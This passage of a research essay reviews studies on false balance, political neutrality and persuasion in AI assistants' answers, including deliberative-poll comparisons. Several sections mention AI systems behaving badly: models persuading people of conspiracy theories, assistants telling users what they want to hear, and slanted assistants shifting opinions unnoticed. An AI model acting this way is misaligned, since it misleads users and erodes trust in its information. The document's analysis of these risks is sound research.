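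Novelty has the weakest support. The Fox News viewers who watched CNN seem to have changed their minds because they learned things their usual channel had left out, but they saw mostly one side's coverage. Kuhn and Lao found that thinking about a topic matters more than new evidence, which counts against novelty. None of the experiments with mixed evidence gave some people familiar arguments and others new ones of the same length and strength.

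That experiment would be easy to run with a chatbot, which can ask users what they have already heard. If novelty matters as much as the Bayesian example implies, the best two-sided answer for a committed supporter of stricter gun laws would cover her own side's familiar arguments briefly and give most of its space to the strongest opposing argument she hasn't heard. An opponent would get a very different answer. Each answer would look slanted to anyone who read it alone, and would probably score badly on a test that measures how much space each side gets.

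## Balanced answers on questions of fact

An argument may be new to a reader because her usual sources left it out, either unfairly or because it is wrong. Someone who has read a lot about vaccines may not know the latest argument that they cause autism, and an assistant that devoted half its answer to it would leave her worse informed.

The two-sided format suits disputes over values, which no study can settle. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to journalists who use the same format for verifiable facts. One of its examples is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it was fine for others to keep questioning this.

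A balanced answer to a factual question can mislead readers about how much experts agree. People rarely stage a debate about something nearly all experts agree on, so a reader who sees one expert on each side may reasonably conclude that the experts are divided. If 97 out of 100 of them agree, that conclusion is false, even if the answer quoted both experts accurately.

### Vaccines and autism

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only the claims against, one only the claims for, and one was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

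Dixon and Clarke's analysis suggests that people became less certain because they thought the experts disagreed. This is plausible, but the researchers randomised which articles people read, not what they believed about experts, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the article had an effect. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which those who read the balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

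Something similar may have happened in Britain during the controversy over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The Open University's *MMR and the media* cites a survey in which the share of people who thought the evidence was equal on both sides rose from 39% in April 2002 to 53% in October. The survey can't show that balanced coverage caused the rise.

### When readers know the true figures

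Dixon and Clarke's readers had little besides the article to go on. An assistant could tell people how many experts hold each view, but Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that this does not entirely prevent the mistake.

Koehler used a panel of economists from leading American universities who regularly vote on statements about policy. He showed each of 393 people one statement and the percentage of the panel who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some also saw short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

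| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

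Everyone then estimated how much the economists agreed. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, where most economists took the same side, people who had read the two comments perceived clearly less agreement than people who had seen only the percentages, and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the other two statements, where the economists were split, the comments made little difference.

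Koehler found the same tendency in three experiments with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked or disliked a film, and some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Those who read the excerpts were slightly worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was largest (0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 and 0.35) when Koehler made people rate each excerpt to ensure they read it. The effect might be larger still in an assistant's answer, where the arguments take up most of the text and a percentage is easy to skim past.

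One possible reason is that people do not allow enough for how the examples they see were chosen. Koehler cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a cruel prison guard and thought worse of guards in general, even when they knew he was not typical. Similarly, a reader may know that an economist represents 2% of the panel and still give his view too much weight.

These experiments measured what people thought the experts believed, and Koehler avoided subjects people were likely to have strong opinions about. A partisan might be quicker to dismiss the lone dissenter, or to side with him.

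### Does stating the weight of evidence repair the damage?

Imundo and Rapp (2021) got a more encouraging result in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when it appeared with a mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But people who then read a statement of what most experts believed did not lower their estimates, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific consensus. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes the researchers' view that such a statement can protect the consensus while "allowing for fringe voices to be heard".

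This seems to contradict Koehler, but the results may differ because they rest on different comparisons. In an invented example, a reader guesses that 70% of scientists accept a claim that 97% accept. Two opposing comments alone would lower her guess to 60%, the true figure alone would raise it to 95%, and the figure and comments together would raise it to 85%. Koehler compared people who saw the figure and the comments with people who saw only the figure, and so would report a loss of ten points. A researcher who compared her final guess with her original one would report a gain of fifteen. If this explains the difference, stating the weight of evidence more than offsets the harm done by the opposing comments, but readers would be more accurate still without the comments.

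A newer experiment supports Koehler. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, Han, Snook and Day (2026) told 307 people that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Adding three comments from each side still lowered people's estimates of expert agreement and their support for policies based on it. Warning people about false balance made little difference.

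A warning did help in Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. Across three experiments, 887 people watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Inviting five advocates of vaccination and one opponent, instead of three of each, did not measurably reduce the opponent's influence. A short explanation of false balance beforehand reduced it in the two experiments that tested this. The warning may have given people more new information here than in Han's experiment, where everyone already knew the experts' verdict. The result for the five advocates is a reason to doubt that an assistant can convey the weight of evidence merely by giving the stronger side more space, so it probably has to state that weight explicitly.

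Even a clear statement of the scientific consensus may change what people think experts believe more than it changes what they believe themselves. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. A single message about the consensus raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the facts by only 0.12.

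None of these experiments was designed to measure polarisation. Polarisation can fall when people are misinformed as well as when they are informed. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that vaccines do not cause autism and her brother is 45% sure. If a falsely balanced answer lowers her to 80% and leaves him where he was, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 35. If a weight-of-evidence answer raises her to 97% and him to 62%, the gap also shrinks to 35. Someone who measured only the gap would consider the two answers equally good.

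### A chatbot that conspiracy believers liked

All of this evidence comes from articles, comments and videos. An assistant might present false balance to please a user who sounds doubtful. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in 135,000 replies from three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. As users became more sceptical, the models did not shift to false balance, and Meta's Llama asserted the climate consensus almost three times as often. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker. These models are much smaller than the assistants most people use, which may behave differently.

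In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) studied the users instead. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change, four mainstream and four "alternative", and summarised whichever articles the user clicked on. Two of the alternative articles described a secret plot, and the other two opposed climate alarmism. After reading at least four summaries, people rated Infobot on scales from 1 to 7. One study compared 84 Americans who believed in many conspiracy theories with 93 who believed in few. The other compared 23 people who believed in conspiracies about climate change with 35 who did not.

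| Average rating | Many conspiracy beliefs | Few | Climate conspiracy believers | Non-believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 5.48 | 4.39 | 5.54 | 4.54 |
| Attitude towards it | 5.98 | 4.55 | 6.25 | 5.19 |
| Intention to use it | 5.86 | 4.05 | 6.09 | 4.91 |

The researchers had expected conspiracy believers to trust the chatbot less. They suggest that these people feel the mainstream media shut out alternative views, and so appreciated a source that included those views.

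Dubey and colleagues conclude that balanced chatbots are a promising way to reduce polarisation, but they measured only what people thought of the chatbot, not whether anyone's beliefs about climate change had moved or whether the two groups had come closer together. They also did not test a one-sided chatbot for comparison, so people may have liked the novelty or the freedom to choose articles more than the balance. Finally, they excluded anyone who read fewer than four articles or left within 20 seconds, which may have removed some of the people who disliked the chatbot.

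Infobot offered a balanced set of one-sided articles, so it did not give two-sided answers either. A user could meet the minimum by reading only the four alternative articles. In the larger study most people evidently mixed the two kinds, since conspiracy believers opened 184 mainstream articles and 153 alternative ones. But the believers spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles.

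Dubey raised the main difficulty in an interview for Dolan (2026), *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, asking "is balance always desirable?" Dubey acknowledged that the balance that made the chatbot appealing could also legitimise misinformation. Scientists do not seriously dispute that climate change is happening. If conspiracy believers trusted Infobot because it gave a hoax theory the same standing as climate science, an assistant that reported the scientific consensus might lose their trust.

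Trust also doesn't show that a source is accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue either for or against conspiracy theories. People who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard the case against.

### Separating facts from values in one answer

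Infobot's headlines mixed disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Whether climate change is a hoax is a factual question, and the evidence strongly favours one answer, but how much people should sacrifice to slow it depends on their values. When a question combines the two, an assistant can say what the evidence shows on the factual part and present the competing views on the rest.

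For example, a user might ask whether the government should replace fuel-economy rules for cars with a carbon tax.

| Part of the question | Suitable form | What the assistant could write |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy cuts emissions more cheaply? | Weight of evidence | In a survey of economists at leading US universities, 93% said the tax, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed |
| Who would pay more under each policy? | Weight of evidence | What studies find for poorer households and for people who drive long distances, and how far they agree |
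| How should the costs be shared, and how much should people give up now for later generations? | Two-sided | The strongest reasons for each position, with no verdict |
| Should the government make the change? | Conditional | Which answers to the earlier parts would favour the tax, and which would count against it |

A user who opposes the tax can accept the economists' verdict and still reject the policy because she thinks it unfair to rural drivers. She may accept the verdict more readily because the answer doesn't require her to give up her values, though none of the experiments above tested this.

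On the minimum wage, the same method of reporting the evidence honestly would produce an answer that looks two-sided, because Koehler's panel split 38% to 36% on whether a rise would make jobs noticeably harder to find. Asked whether immigration raises crime and should therefore be cut, the assistant would report what studies find about crime, and for which groups and places. It would then explain that people also weigh other things, such as wages, duties to refugees and national identity.

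Facts and values are not always easy to separate. One economist who rejected the statement about taxi fares thought that higher fares at busy times were "probably a good policy", but objected that some people would lose and that "Efficiency is NOT the same as welfare!" Much of that disagreement is about what should count as a benefit. The published dissent on the carbon tax argues that neither the tax nor fuel-economy rules would work on the scale required, not that the rules are cheaper. An assistant would misrepresent either comment by presenting it as the other side of a factual dispute, so it needs to check what a dissenter disputes.

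### Who decides which facts are settled?

The choice of which questions get a weight-of-evidence answer can itself be partisan. A company could declare its own side's beliefs settled and treat the other side's as matters of opinion. Even an honest company might trust experts who share its political assumptions. A conservative who suspects this has little reason to be reassured by a chatbot's answer that the science is clear.

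The best reply is that the assistant doesn't have to declare anything settled. The journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody, whom both Koehler and Schmid's team quote, asks reporters to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell their audience, not to decide for themselves what is true. An assistant can apply the same rule to a 93% majority and a 38% plurality by reporting the split each time. It can also report public opinion separately, which would avoid the conflict in OpenAI's rule between how widely a view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

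Naming the source lets other people check the judgement. "Economists agree" gives a critic almost nothing to examine. If the assistant gives the panel, the date and the exact statement, a critic can find out who the economists were, object that the question was slanted, or point to a later survey with a different result.

The assistant still has to use discretion in choosing whom to count. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 was presented as a statement by experts who rejected the consensus on climate change. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it. An assistant that reported only that 105 experts disagreed would have misled its users. If it had also named the declaration, anyone could have discovered the problem. Few users will look up a source, but a single critic who does can publish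 the mistake.

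## Whether people on both sides accept a balanced answer

A balanced answer can't influence people who refuse to read it or don't believe it, and partisans have a reputation for reacting in these ways. People with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If people reacted to chatbots the same way, a balanced answer would annoy both sides.

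### Neutrality as equal approval

The AI companies test for political balance by scoring their models' text. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead define neutrality by how readers react, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They argue that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust in a shared source of information, so the neutral answer to a question about values is the one both sides approve of equally and as much as possible.

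For an issue with two sides, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be each side's average approval of an answer y, from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard any answer for which another answer gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P. Moving from one of these to another raises one side's approval only by lowering the other's.

The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest:

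y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Here "argmin" means the y that makes the expression smallest. Stray and colleagues call y* the maximum equal approval answer.

Equal approval alone would be too easy to achieve. If an assistant refused to discuss abortion, both sides might rate the refusal 0.2. But if another answer got 0.6 from both sides, the refusal would not be on the frontier. Along the frontier, one side's approval falls as the other's rises, so in theory the two are exactly equal at only one point. In practice, researchers can only compare the answers they have tested.

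### How readers rated 1,600 answers

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they took ten questions that ranged from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it, nearly all from Reddit posts. Examples include the neutral question "What are your opinions on gun control?" and a slanted question about why affirmative action isn't racist.

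Five models answered each of the 200 questions in about 150 words, with no instructions about politics. GPT-5.4 then wrote three more answers to each question: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one. The balanced answer opened by acknowledging both views, gave each side a paragraph of the same length, and closed by describing the trade-offs. The researchers varied which side came first.

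The 7,434 American participants stated their positions on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or how. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 1.

| Type of answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the maximum equal approval answer |
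|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The "conservative side" means everyone who took the more conservative position on that issue, whatever their party. Most participants who rated four issues were on the conservative side of some and the liberal side of others.

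The averages illustrate both steps of the definition. Both sides liked Grok's answers almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers, so Grok's are not on the frontier. GPT-5.4's default answers are on the frontier, because no other type pleased the liberal side as much without pleasing the conservative side less. But the gap between the two sides was 0.12 for these answers, compared with 0.01 for the balanced answers.

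Stray and colleagues made this comparison separately for each issue, but only about 186 people on average rated each type of answer on each issue, so chance will have decided some of the close comparisons. The overall averages are more reliable, although they come from an online panel that was younger than the general population and had more women than men.

Compared with Claude's default answers, the balanced format raised approval by 0.04 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.01 among liberals. A company whose assistant already satisfies liberals would therefore have little to lose by adopting the format.

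### What balance costs

Each side most liked an answer that argued only its own case, but not by much. With the balanced answer instead, average approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 on the conservative side and from 0.75 to 0.69 on the liberal side, or about 8% in both cases. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by 2% or less. People evidently recognised the balanced answer as fair even when they preferred their own side's case.

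A balanced answer is a good compromise for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer, because the opposing side's case alone gets less than 0.5 approval. An assistant that could guess each reader's politics would get the highest approval by telling everyone they were right. Stray and colleagues think the loss of approval from being balanced is small enough for assistants to keep partisan users, but they didn't observe anyone choosing between assistants.

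The loss was much larger on some issues. Among people who want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases, the balanced answer lost 26% compared with the one that took their side. Among supporters of moving money from the police to social services, it lost 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to participants objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

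Someone can reject a balanced answer without being closed-minded. OpenAI exempts slavery from its rule against taking sides, and a reader who believes that abortion kills a child may see abortion as a similar case. A balanced answer implies that reasonable people can differ on abortion, and this reader disagrees.

The hostile media effect also appeared, but in few people. Only 4% of the balanced answers got very low ratings across all seven statements, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. Stray and colleagues had a model sort the comments on the disliked balanced answers, and it classed 45% of the comments as complaints about one-sidedness, even though each answer gave both sides a paragraph of equal length.

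Politically charged questions lowered approval, especially of the default answers. This matters because angry users may most need a fair account of the other side. But the participants were rating answers to questions they hadn't written. A conservative who reads an answer to a liberal's angry question is in a different position from the liberal who asked it, and the overall result doesn't separate them. Someone who asks an angry question and gets a calm, two-sided answer might be more annoyed than these ratings suggest.

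Stray and colleagues measured approval, not changes of opinion. They asked participants for their positions before showing them the answers but not afterwards, so their results can't show whether balanced answers moved people closer together, pushed them apart or had no effect. Some people may have approved of an answer because it left their opinion unchanged.

### Which answers seem slanted

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people whether AI models' answers to 30 questions favoured a political side. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models head to head, without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations. The *Washington Post* later put the same questions to newer models.

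Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant. The hostile media effect could explain some of that difference, but not why Democrats also saw answers as slanted towards their own side.

One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was yes, on the grounds that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and readers judged it left-leaning.

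The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. A Google model's answer to the death penalty question included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that no consensus existed. Readers saw less slant in answers written under this instruction, rated their quality higher, and were more likely to trust them and to say they would consider using the model. Polarization Research Lab reports that the reduction in perceived slant was especially large among Republicans.

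These answers were more ambivalent than the usual ones and used words such as "complex" and "careful" more often, so part of the improvement may come from sounding cautious. An assistant could add such words without giving the other side's best argument, and readers who didn't know that argument might still be satisfied.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people judged unslanted. Hall infers that Americans don't want an assistant that echoes their politics.

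Hall's finding may be compatible with the finding by Stray and colleagues that each side preferred its own case, although the two seem to conflict. A reader who agrees with a one-sided answer may not notice its slant. She would then count in Hall's data as someone who liked an unslanted answer, and in Stray's as someone who liked her own side's case. The results may also differ because Hall compared parties, while Stray's team compared people with opposing positions on each issue. A Republican who opposes the death penalty, for example, may dislike a "Republican" answer about it.

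The test of the neutrality instruction is better evidence than Hall's quality ratings, because the researchers altered the answers and saw how the ratings changed. It shows that a company can fairly easily make an assistant more acceptable to sceptics, but not that the answers became more accurate. Hall warns that what people consider neutral may be factually wrong.

Perceptions can also change quickly as companies update their models. In Hall's later round, people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, but in the study by Stray and colleagues, Grok was the only one whose default answers had almost no overall lean. Its answers still leaned strongly on individual issues, appealing more to liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and more to conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Someone who asked it about only one of these issues could easily conclude that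 it was biased.

### Rewriting the other side's headlines

Assistants also summarise articles that take a side, and the wording of those summaries could affect whether opponents read them. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini edit the headlines and short descriptions of opinion pieces from MSNBC, a liberal news channel.

In their first experiment, the model replaced emotive words with milder ones, changing "attack" to "criticism", for example. Each of 176 Republicans saw ten headlines, some original and some edited. The editing made no difference to how trustworthy or complete they found a headline, or to how willing they were to consider its point of view, even though conservatives could notice the reduced slant. When 100 other conservatives compared the versions side by side, they rated the edited ones as slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared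 with 63.1 for the originals.

In the second experiment, the model could restructure whole sentences. It turned "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" into a headline about Trump's "recent stance" on the act, "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives found headlines edited this way more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the changes.

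However, the researchers had told the model to match "a conservative communication style", so they tested tailoring to one audience rather than neutrality. The new headline also makes a weaker claim, because it says only that some people hold the view the original asserted. Conservatives may have been more receptive partly because there was less to object to. An assistant that softened every argument until opponents accepted it could win approval without telling them what the other side really thinks.

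The researchers also had six language models play the human participants. All six predicted that the word swaps would work, and three wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the deeper edits. Hall likewise reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from people's. A company that relies on a model to grade its assistant's balance may therefore misjudge how balanced users find the assistant.

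### A warning about bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether trust changes how much an assistant influences opinions, which none of the studies above measured. Their preregistered experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans.

Each participant believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. They discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to persuade participants of the economists' view while staying truthful. Participants got a counter-argument on a largely factual question, not a two-sided answer.

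Before the conversation, chance decided what each participant saw:

- a blank screen
- a note that models can have biases, which AI companies try to correct
- a light warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party
- a strong warning, which added information about the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party

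Agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0 to 4 scale among people who saw the blank screen, 0.93 points among those who saw the light warning, and 0.86 points among those who saw the strong one. The light warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9–35%) and the strong warning by 28% (16–40%). Of the people who saw the blank screen, 34.4% completely abandoned their belief, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong warning.

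The warnings worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that strong partisans reacted more. People who saw the strong warning also wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that suspicion makes people scrutinise a chatbot's arguments the way Taber and Lodge's students scrutinised opposing ones.

Afterwards, those who had seen the strong warning trusted AI chatbots slightly less (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. The second effect could matter more in the long run, since one conversation probably has little lasting influence on people who don't have another.

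But even after the strong warning, the assistant was still almost three quarters as persuasive. An assistant can correct people without having a perfect reputation, and thinking that it sides with the other party did not, on average, make them believe a false claim more strongly.

Unequal trust could still widen the gap between parties even if the correction doesn't backfire. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both start at 3 on the 0 to 4 scale. If both trust the assistant, both fall to 1.80. If Republicans instead respond like people who saw the strong warning, they fall only to 2.14, which creates a party gap of 0.34 even though both parties moved towards the economists' view. If Republicans had started at 2.5, the gap would have shrunk, because the more trusting Democrats would have started further from the economists' view.

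This imbalance already exists to some degree. Among people who saw the blank screen, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Making an assistant seem fair to Republicans may therefore do more than making it more persuasive to keep the parties' factual beliefs from drifting apart.

### Trust also helps a slanted assistant

In the warning experiment, the chatbot was about 40% more persuasive without the strong warning than with it (1.20 points compared with 0.86). It argued for what most economists believe, but the extra influence presumably came from people's trust rather than from the arguments being right. If so, trust would also make a chatbot more persuasive when it argued for something false or one-sided. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test this, since their chatbot always had instructions to be truthful.

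People also don't always notice a slant. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the participants' attitudes moved towards it. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift.

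A warning helped against a chatbot but not against suggested text, possibly because people in a conversation can see that the chatbot is arguing with them and can argue back. A suggestion of a few words contains no open argument, and it becomes part of the writer's own essay once she accepts it. A slanted two-sided answer probably falls between these cases, because it looks like information but the reader can still disagree with it.

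Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment that tested a voter guide built on a language model, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. The guide drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and its users rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, the guide's users became more likely to say they would vote, chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences, and felt less animosity towards the other party.

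The results are encouraging, and the fall in animosity is unusual for a tool that only provides information. But everyone assigned to use the guide got the same version, so the experiment can't show how much of its influence came from trust. A guide with the same tone but a biased selection of facts might also have changed how people planned to vote.

Many voters already treat ordinary assistants as neutral researchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt and asked Claude for help. Claude linked to voter guides and described the races, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. Given her goal, the advice may have been a reasonable tactical judgement, but she would have had difficulty telling whether it instead reflected a slight preference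 for Bass.

If both sides trust a slanted assistant equally, it may move everyone's views in the same direction by the same amount, a shift that researchers could not detect from the party gap or the standard deviation. If only one party trusted the assistant, it would influence fewer people, and researchers might at least notice the change in the party gap.

Stray and colleagues expect readers to provide some protection, because people object to weak arguments for their own side and misleading ones for the other. This probably works for obvious omissions, such as leaving deterrence out of an answer about the death penalty. It works less well when the reader has never heard the missing argument. The conspiracy believers who trusted Infobot also show that people can approve of a source because it treats a false claim as worth considering.

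Committed advocates would be better at judging what an answer leaves out. A company could ask experienced campaigners for and against stricter gun laws whether a two-sided answer contains their strongest argument, and publish their objections alongside ordinary readers' approval ratings. If ordinary readers on both sides approved of an answer but the campaigners on one side said it left out their best point, the company would have found a slant that approval ratings alone did not show.

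## What conversations with ordinary assistants do to political views

Asking people whether they approve of an answer or notice a slant in it doesn't show whether it changed their opinions. Only a few studies have measured how default assistants affect political opinions. The most direct one compares chatbots with the deliberative poll, an older method of getting people to consider both sides of an issue.

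### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. A poll has five steps:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the population.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with differing views checks these for accuracy and balance.
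3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, which the researchers put together at random. A moderator raises arguments from both sides without giving an opinion.
4. Each group agrees on questions to ask a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original survey again, in confidence.

The groups never vote or try to reach agreement, so people have little reason to go along with the majority.

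In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report that the participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. The parties started out extremely polarised on 26 of these, meaning that at least 15% of each party took the strongest possible position, at opposite ends of the scale, and most other members with an opinion leaned towards the same end as those in their party. By the end of the weekend, the parties had moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26, and affective polarisation had fallen considerably. A control group of 844 people, who answered the same questions but did not attend, hardly changed their policy opinions.

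| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.06 | 3.7 → 4.54 | 5.21 → 4.52 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On refugees, Republicans and Democrats moved in the same direction, and the gap between them shrank because Republicans moved further. On the Green New Deal, a programme of investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew slightly, though chance could explain the increase.

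The most extreme participants seem to have changed the most. Republicans who had rated the refugee proposal 10 gave it an average of 6.49 afterwards. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean.

Like a two-sided answer from an assistant, the briefing materials give the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. However, in earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion with opponents may therefore account for most of the change in opinion. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News (2021) that participants "began to see one another as human beings". An assistant can provide the briefing and answer questions as an expert would, but it can't introduce the user to someone a policy would affect.

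Even this much deliberation had little lasting effect on policy opinions. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, participants moved to the right, from 4.26 to 4.79, and then back to 4.34. Compared with the control group, participants showed no clear lasting change in their policy opinions, but they did vote differently a year later, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

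### The same proposals, discussed with a chatbot

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had people discuss them with chatbots. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should be allowed to give offensive answers. The rest were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the polls, so they could not test chatbots on the topic where America in One Room had some of its largest effects.

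Each of the 4,088 American participants was randomly assigned one of 12 political topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of them discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. On average, the political conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

The researchers encouraged participants to explore their own views and gave them an editable opening message asking the chatbot to be a "discussion partner". In the political conversations, the models' only hidden instruction was to keep their name and maker secret. The models were therefore close to default assistants, although the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude also follow instructions from their makers.

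About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This was true of the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but the travel group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues find this reassuring because they consider deliberative polling a legitimate way to influence opinions.

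The chatbots did not match the polls in reducing polarisation.

| Change in | After chatbot conversations | After deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, political proposals | +0.11 | -0.13 |
| Standard deviation, proposals about chatbots | +0.10 | -0.13 |
| Party gap | +0.03 (p = 0.71) | -0.31 (p = 0.02) |

The result for the party gap is fairly informative, even though the researchers had not preregistered that analysis. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.16 points either way, so the conversations are very unlikely to have narrowed the gap as much as the polls did. The rise in the standard deviation is less certain, because it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). It is also small, about a sixth of the rise in the earlier four-person example.

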